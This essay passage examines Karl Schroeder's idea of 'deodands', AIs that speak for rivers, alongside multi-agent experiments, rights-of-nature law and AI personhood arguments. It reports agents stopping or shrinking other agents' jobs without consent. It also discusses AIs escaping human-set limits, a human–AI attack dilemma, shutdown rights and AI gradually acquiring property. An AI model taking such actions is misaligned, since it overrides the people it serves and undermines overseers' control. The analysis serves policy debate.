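
The separate agents failed in several ways. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the group bookings, somebody nearly always messaged the agent placing the order about the special request, but the message reached that agent's working memory in time in only 47 to 67 percent of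 cases. A river's AI could similarly sign away water before it had taken in an objection from the AI of a marsh downstream.

Schroeder's nested systems resemble one of the remedies that worked. The researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank the work by value. Groups of four and eight then did better than the coordinator, but the largest groups did not. A watershed's AI could be the lead agent for the rivers and marshes within it, although it would have interests of its own.

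Firm rules also helped. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, well above the coordinator. For the group bookings, the researchers reran failed cases with software that stopped an agent from checking out until it had read its messages. The Opus 5 agents then honored the request in 73 percent of those cases, compared with 46 percent in reruns without the software. Deodands would probably need similar rules, such as a ban on signing any water contract before reading the neighbors' objections.

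The comparison is a little unfair to separate agents, because the coordinator had information about what every user wanted. No single AI would have that information about every river, and an AI with authority over all of them would have the kind of power that makes Tarsney's prediction more worrying. It may be acceptable to waste some water in order to keep deodands separate.

Another experiment gives Schroeder's idea some support. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete, and all the agents saw the same record. Groups running the model Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when the researchers also gave each agent a different number, and fell to 5.12 when they gave all nine the same number. The agents seem to have done better when something led them to choose differently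 from one another. Deodands that identified with different places would have such differences built in, even if they all ran on the same model.

### The Winds of *Ventus*

Schroeder's novel *Ventus* contains a counterexample to his argument, written years before he made it. The Winds, the AIs that run the planet in the novel, treat the human settlers as invaders and prevent them from developing technology. SF Encyclopedia's *Schroeder, Karl* describes the result as a regimented dystopia that grew out of the machines' utopian aims. The Winds are looking after a living world, as deodands are meant to, rather than seeking power for its own sake.

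Shenoy put this case to Schroeder, who answered with the general argument that leads to the Mighty Brick but did not explain why the Winds had turned out so differently from the brick. On his own account, an AI is as safe as the thing it is about, and a planet's ecology is not always safe for people. Rivers flood, and healthy wetlands can breed mosquitoes that carry malaria. His claim that nature's interests align closely with human interests is plausible for clean water and a stable climate over many decades, but much less so for a farmer who needs to irrigate this summer or a town on a flood plain.

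A better reply is that the two designs differ. The Winds invented their own categories, lost the ability to communicate with people and had physical control of a planet. A deodand starts with a human definition of its river and has to work through contracts and courts, where people can argue back. This is a fair defense of deodands, but it makes their safety depend much more on the limits people place on them than on their identity as rivers. A deodand that escaped those limits could become something like a Wind.

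### Schroeder on superintelligence

Schroeder's confidence about AI also reflects his long-standing view of where technology is heading. According to Danaylov (2012), in *Karl Schroeder*, he considered the Technological Singularity, the idea that technical change will become too rapid for people to follow, possible but not probable in 2012, and he proposed the Technological Maximum as an alternative. The Maximum arrives when computers can evolve designs quickly by a kind of natural selection. A character in his novel *The Sunless Countries* explains that everybody then has the same perfect model of physics, so nobody can build a machine that others can't duplicate, which results in a stalemate.

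By 2022 Schroeder could describe how this might happen in more familiar terms. He asked Devost to imagine a program like the image generator Midjourney that produced plans for devices instead of pictures. A person could ask for something that toasts bread and get a design for a toaster. Technology would advance in a few jumps and then level off, because people who could get any device by asking for it would have nothing left to invent. In March 2025 Schroeder published an essay, "I Am the Very Model of a Singularitarian", which calls the Singularity "a ridiculous idea" and predicts the Maximum instead.

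Even if Schroeder is right about the Maximum, that would not rule out superintelligence. A machine that could design any possible device on request would be better than every human engineer, which is much of what people mean by the word. The stalemate also requires everybody to have the physics model, the computing power and the raw materials at about the same time. A company or country that reached the Maximum a year before its rivals could use that year to keep them from catching up.

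In the subtitle of his essay "Alien Politics", from about March 2026, he advises readers not to worry about superintelligent AI and to design a political system that "gives standing to the incomprehensible", according to Reletter's page for his newsletter, *Unapocalyptic*. Standing is the right to bring a case or have a say. The proposal suits thalience, since a truly nonhuman voice may be hard for humans to understand. But it fits badly with his advice not to worry. A society that gives rights to something it cannot understand has more reason to worry about what that thing can do, because it can't easily check whether the thing will keep an agreement.

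Two months later, in *Where Do You Make the Cut?*, Schroeder (2026) did warn that people are starting to let systems they do not control define what is real, and what counts as a person or a thing. Once AI and the "power structure backing it" set the terms, he writes, they win every argument. He borrows the philosopher Alain Badiou's idea of an Event, a situation that no existing category describes. Unlike a building fire, which is a crisis everybody understands, AI that makes important decisions about people is an Event because the law has no category that fits it.

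Another of his examples is the dispute over Indigenous data. Scientists may treat measurements of salmon as neutral information, free for anyone to collect and train a model on. For a community that has looked after the salmon for centuries, that knowledge is part of their relationship with the fish and can't be separated from it. The makers of a salmon deodand would face this dispute at once, because they would need the measurements. The essay also shows that Schroeder's optimism has limits. He fears AI much more as a tool of its owners than as an agent with its own plans.

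That fear is reasonable, but AI's progress during 2026 makes the other one hard to dismiss. In November, Levent Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers (Sloan, 2026, *The human voice*). Many OpenAI agents working together had already produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of another famous prize problem. Hao and Ho note that models increasingly help build their own successors. AI is not yet better than people at everything, but the idea of much more capable AI is no longer ridiculous.

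The Mighty Brick argument assumes the AI has godlike intelligence, so it does not depend on slow progress. But faster progress would change how a deodand is built. Its makers would probably start with a general model that could already write software and negotiate, and then train it to identify with a river. The resulting system would have a modest identity but far more ability than a river needs.

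## Law, personhood and who speaks for nature

In a 2022 conversation with Devost, published by OODA Loop, Schroeder said that deodands were not far off, because the law had already made some natural systems legal persons. He gave the example of the Magpie River in Quebec and said that attaching an AI to such a river would create "an entirely new kind of agency in the world". Rivers have become legal persons, as he said, but the powers that come with personhood vary a great deal, and so far only people have used them.

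### Two rivers and a lake

New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in March 2017. The law was part of a settlement with the Whanganui iwi, the Māori tribes of the river, over the Crown's past conduct. According to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a database of such laws, the settlement included a payment of NZ$80 million and took more than two decades to negotiate. Under the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, the river is an "indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea, with all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person.

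An office called Te Pou Tupua, the river's "human face", exercises all of these on its behalf. The iwi nominate one of its two holders, a government minister nominates the other, and the two sides appoint them jointly. Turama Hawira and Dame Tariana Turia were the first, in November 2017, according to Discover Whanganui's *Te Awa Tupua legislation*. Gerrard Albert, who led the negotiations for the iwi, told the Whanganui Chronicle that "someone's actually got to speak for this legal person". A separate group of up to 17 members, with seats for tourism, farming and the electricity company Genesis Energy, draws up a strategy for the river's health.

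The Act transferred the Crown's parts of the riverbed to the river, but it left private property rights unchanged and created no new rights to water or fish. *Fluid personality*, a legal study of the Act, criticises it for continuing to exclude Māori from owning fresh water. The lack of water rights would also severely limit a deodand. An AI speaking for the Whanganui could sue, manage land and take part in planning decisions, but it could not let a farm take extra water in exchange for planting trees, because the river has no water rights to trade.

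The Magpie River's personhood has a weaker legal basis. The Innu Council of Ekuanitshit, a First Nation government, passed a resolution in January 2021, and the Minganie Regional County Municipality passed a parallel one in February, as Kauffman, Haas and colleagues record in *Minganie County (Canada) Resolution* (2025). The resolutions give the river nine rights, including freedom from pollution and standing in court. Neither Quebec's legislature nor Canada's has passed a law backing them.

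Accounts differ on who acts for the Magpie River. Kauffman and colleagues name the members of the Innu Council as its guardians, while Nature Canada's *Magpie River* says the two governments appoint them jointly. The original announcement, CPAWS's *For the first time, a river is granted official rights* (2021), mentioned only "potential legal guardians". In *Quebec's Magpie river is granted personhood*, Raymer (2021) expected the recognition to be used mainly to press the Quebec government to protect the river. Schroeder's example may therefore be closer to a lobbying campaign than to a legal foundation for an AI.

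In August 2014, pollution in Lake Erie made the tap water in Toledo, Ohio, undrinkable for nearly three days. Residents collected over ten thousand signatures for a Lake Erie Bill of Rights, and in February 2019 about 60 percent of 16,215 voters approved adding it to the city's charter. It gave the lake and its watershed the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". It let the city or any resident sue to enforce that right, rather than naming a guardian to speak for the lake.

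A farm business sued the day after the vote. On February 27, 2020, Judge Jack Zouhary of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio struck down the whole amendment in *Order Invalidating Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2020). He ruled that a city cannot override state law to govern a lake that borders four states and two countries, and that nobody could tell what the right to flourish prohibited. It might prohibit spreading fertilizer, but also catching fish, pulling up weeds or driving a gas-fueled vehicle.

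A deodand would not by itself solve the problem of vagueness, even though its designers would have to turn "flourish" into numbers, such as a ceiling on phosphorus. Zouhary mentioned an ordinance in Madison, Wisconsin, that restricted phosphorus fertilizers and survived a court challenge. He faulted the amendment's drafters for avoiding the hard choices between environmental protection and economic activity. If an AI made those choices inside its own model, farmers would be just as unsure what the law allowed. A legislature would have to adopt the numbers first, and then an ordinary inspector could enforce many of them without an AI.

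### The law by 2026

Rights of nature kept spreading after the Toledo ruling. According to the Pagosa Daily Post essay *20th Anniversary of 'Rights of Nature'* (2026), they began with a 2006 ordinance on sewage sludge in Tamaqua, Pennsylvania, and more than 60 local and tribal governments in the United States and more than 35 countries now recognise them in some way.

Legal recognition of nature takes many forms. Eleven English councils have adopted a charter that recognises the River Avon as a living entity with rights but doesn't make it a legal person, according to Goodlede's *Rights of Nature spreads as councils adopt River Avon Charter*. In Colombia, courts have already recognised the rights of particular rivers, and a 20-article bill would turn those rulings into a national system. Supporters welcomed the bill in August 2026, and International Rivers' *Environmental and Social Organizations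 Welcome the Introduction of Colombia's River Rights Bill* (2026) gives their case for it. On September 24, Panama, Tonga and Vanuatu launched a coalition to seek a United Nations declaration on the rights of nature. The coalition doesn't commit its members to any particular law, according to Goodlede's *Nature has rights*.

Florida, Ohio and Idaho, by contrast, have stopped their local governments from passing rights-of-nature laws, according to Debele's *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence*. Utah went further in May 2024, when Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) began forbidding government bodies in the state to grant or recognise legal personhood for artificial intelligence, bodies of water, land, plants or nonhuman animals. A deodand for the Great Salt Lake could not be granted personhood there, because the law excludes both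 lakes and AIs. The Missouri House of Representatives' bill *HB 2286* contains almost the same list.

Representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a Kentucky law in September 2026 to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Laws like this would presumably still let a conservation charity buy a riverbank and use an AI to help manage it. The charity would be the legal person, and its human directors would answer for what the AI did.

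### Could an AI hold the office?

An AI could probably start as an adviser to the Whanganui River's two representatives without any change in the law. They have all the powers reasonably necessary for their job, so they could pay for sensors and an AI, read its advice and overrule it. They might also let it order water tests or draft objections to a building permit, while remaining responsible for the results.

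Parliament would have to amend the Act before an AI could replace a representative. The people who nominate a representative must be satisfied that the nominee has the "mana, skills, knowledge, and experience" for the work. An AI might have the knowledge, but mana, roughly authority or standing, depends on how a community regards somebody. Representatives must also find ways to consult the iwi and report to them.

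Liability would need new rules too. The Act protects the representatives from personal liability only when they act in good faith. A court can question a person about that, but has no settled way to decide whether software acted in good faith. The audit by New Zealand's Auditor-General would be easier to adapt, since an AI can keep a complete record of what it spent.

Somebody would also have to choose the model, decide when to update it and have the power to remove it. Anyone with those powers could change the river's position in a lawsuit by changing the model, whereas a human representative told to change position could at least resign in public.

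### Putting a price on a river

The journalist Anna V. Smith, who responded in Slate to Schroeder's story about mercury, doubted that nature needed a better negotiator. She objected to the story's trading scheme because nobody can sell the relationship between people and nature, so markets will never value it. Prices have also left out much of the harm from pollution, and that harm falls unequally on people and other living things.

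Smith values personhood because it challenges the idea that nature is property. She points out that the Whanganui law centers on the river's relationship with the Māori and the responsibility that comes with it. The law was meant to change how governments, businesses and individuals behave toward the river, only partly through lawsuits.

Schroeder's best reply is that a person can refuse an offer. In carbon trading, a forest is part of the merchandise and its owner decides whether to sell. A forest with a deodand would be one of the traders, and it could turn down a logging company at any price. Charging for damage is also an improvement wherever polluters now pay nothing. But a rational actor of the kind Schroeder describes has a price for most things. As with the moraine, the charter would have to forbid some sales, and then a right, instead of a market, would protect the forest.

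Smith's point about relationships is harder to answer. The Whanganui Act includes the value "I am the River and the River is me", which it explains as an inalienable connection between the iwi and the river, and a responsibility to it. Schroeder wants to build a machine that thinks something similar. The Whanganui iwi already think this, and they managed the river for centuries before colonisation. An AI could help them measure the river's condition, but if the AI took over their role, it would repeat part of the loss that the settlement tried to repair.

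### Corporations as a warning and a model

Doctorow bases his objection to AI personhood on the history of corporate personhood. In Pluralistic in April 2026, he traced that history in America from a nineteenth-century railroad case to modern rulings that let companies spend money on politics and invoke their founders' religious beliefs. He argued that business owners can create such persons in large numbers, each with political rights. In July, in Pluralistic's *"Rights for robots" and the AI slavery fantasy* (2026), he wrote that nature and corporations each gain rights at the other's expense. He expects AI personhood to do the same kind of harm as corporate personhood.

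A deodand combines a natural system with an artificial construct, so his argument seems to count both for and against it. The best reply is that the AI could work for the river, and that rivers and lakes are harder to mass-produce than companies, since nobody can create a second Lake Erie. But a mining company could register a hundred ponds on its own land, supply each with an AI it had trained, and have all of them support its next mine. To prevent this, a public body would have to decide which natural systems qualified and stop anyone with a stake in a pond's decisions from supplying its AI.

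In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein also use corporations as a precedent, but they draw the opposite lesson. They consider AIs that are at least as capable as people and have goals their owners don't want. They argue that people would be safer if such AIs could make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can.

They model the danger as a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and AIs each decide whether to attack the other. If both attack, each side gets a payoff of 1,000. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, because it brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. So both sides attack, and both end up worse off than if they had left each other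 alone.

Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down does little to change this, because humans give something up by granting it and may later take it back. Trade can benefit both sides. In their example, a sale raises the combined benefit to buyer and seller from 2 to 6, but neither will risk going first unless a court can enforce the bargain. If AIs could make enforceable contracts, the gains from a long series of small deals could outweigh the gains from a single attack. Salib and Goldstein don't consider this a complete solution and also discuss legal duties for AIs.

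Doctorow thinks the fear of superintelligence is absurd, like expecting that breeding faster and faster horses will eventually make a mare give birth to a locomotive. The mathematical results of 2026 make that comparison hard to defend. His objection to artificial persons is stronger, because the model is about whether the two sides fight, and corporations did the damage he describes without a war. An AI could likewise come to own the river through decades of peaceful trade.

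A narrower set of rights might reduce this danger. Salib and Goldstein's main proposal covers contracts, property and lawsuits over harm, whereas the rulings Doctorow singles out gave companies political and religious rights. A legislature could grant the first set without the second. However, American courts have been expanding corporate rights for about 150 years, so they might expand these rights too.

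Salib and Goldstein's argument requires an AI to have something to lose if trade breaks down, and deodands suggest another way to meet that requirement. An AI that cared only about its river would have something to lose as soon as the river owned land and money and could enforce its contracts. The AI could then remain a tool in law and still have a reason to keep the peace, but only if it truly cared about the river and not just its sensor readings.

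### Ventriloquism

A deodand could easily fall short of thalience and become a ventriloquist's dummy, because people write its training text, choose its sensors and reward the answers they prefer. If such an AI spoke for the Magpie, listeners might give its makers' opinions the river's authority. This could be worse than open human advocacy, because a machine presented as the river hides the people behind it. With the Whanganui, people know that a minister nominates one of the river's representatives and can take that into account.

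The best reply is to concede that an AI can't speak for a river free of human influence, and to ask whether data from the river can change the AI's conclusions. Suppose a hydropower company and a fishing association each train an AI on the same thirty years of flow, temperature and fish counts. If both AIs conclude that spring floods matter more to the fish than summer flow, and neither sponsor expected or wanted that answer, it probably came from the data. The two AIs could still share a mistake, particularly if they were built on the same general model. The sponsors' decision to count fish would also have shaped the answer.

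An AI that passed this test would be a useful expert witness. Calling it a witness would be more honest than calling it the river, because the other side could then ask who built it, who paid for it and what it had never measured. Human guardians are also accused of presenting their own views as nature's, but the people who appointed them can ask them to explain themselves.

### Attempts to build one

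Schroeder told Devost that he was working on the Deodands Project with "a group of pretty amazing technologists and thinkers". No later news of the project has turned up, so it is unclear whether the group built anything.

The Berlin art collective terra0 documented its work much more fully. Its white paper, *Can an augmented forest own and utilise itself?* (2016), describes a forest that uses smart contracts to sell licences to log its trees, saves the income and eventually buys itself. It could then expand by buying more land, much as Bostrom would predict.

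terra0's first prototype was a tenth of a hectare of woodland east of Berlin, with about 100 conifers. According to Weird Economies' *The development of terra0*, the group tried counting the trees by hand and with drones before settling on satellite images, which needed the least work. But even one set of images a year cost more than the timber could earn, and no buyer wanted so little wood. The group also didn't own the land, and the legal status of smart contracts was unclear.

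The group turned to smaller experiments in 2018. For Flowertokens, people traded digital tokens for individual dahlias while a camera and software tracked each plant's condition. It was unclear how a decentralised system could verify what was happening to a real flower, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. For Premna Daemon, a bonsai tree was fitted with sensors and linked to a smart contract, which requested water, light or trimming by sending a little cryptocurrency to the gallery housing the tree. The payments worked as requests for care, but visitors had donated the money, and people had designed the system that determined when the tree needed something.

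Interspecies money is a related idea in which wild animals would have digital funds to pay for their own protection. Similar proposals for natural resources that own themselves are called "Nature 2.0". It is unclear what pilots of either idea have achieved.

In May 2022, terra0 planted a black gum tree in Pittsburgh on land that a community college had donated. The Carnegie Museum of Art describes the tree as the "de facto owner" of a nonprofit called Pittsburgh Lobby for Tree Personhood. Each year, a smart contract is supposed to issue certificates to the museum for watering and pruning the tree. American law recognises the nonprofit as a person, but not the tree.

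The group's largest project, Autonomous Forest, opened in November 2025 with two plots of mainly birch and alder near Beelitz, southwest of Berlin. A German nonprofit association and a DAO manage them together, according to LAS Art Foundation's *Autonomous Forest* (2025). The project sells NFTs, each corresponding to a patch of forest about 9.5 by 12.4 meters. The association owns the land, but NFT holders can vote on how to run the forest if they temporarily give up the right to sell their tokens. The association must carry out their decisions if these are lawful and fit its mission.

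Peaster (2025), in *The New Autonomous Forest Experiment on Ethereum*, notes that terra0 has reversed its original aim. The 2016 forest was meant to earn its freedom by trading, whereas the new project tries to take land out of the market, as Smith might prefer. In the published design, people vote on the forest's behalf, and the design includes no AI that thinks it is a forest. Seidler (2026), a founder of terra0, explained in the July 2026 talk *Building a DAO Within German Law* that the years of preparation had gone mainly into making the organisation compatible with German law, which was the half of the work Schroeder had thought was already done.
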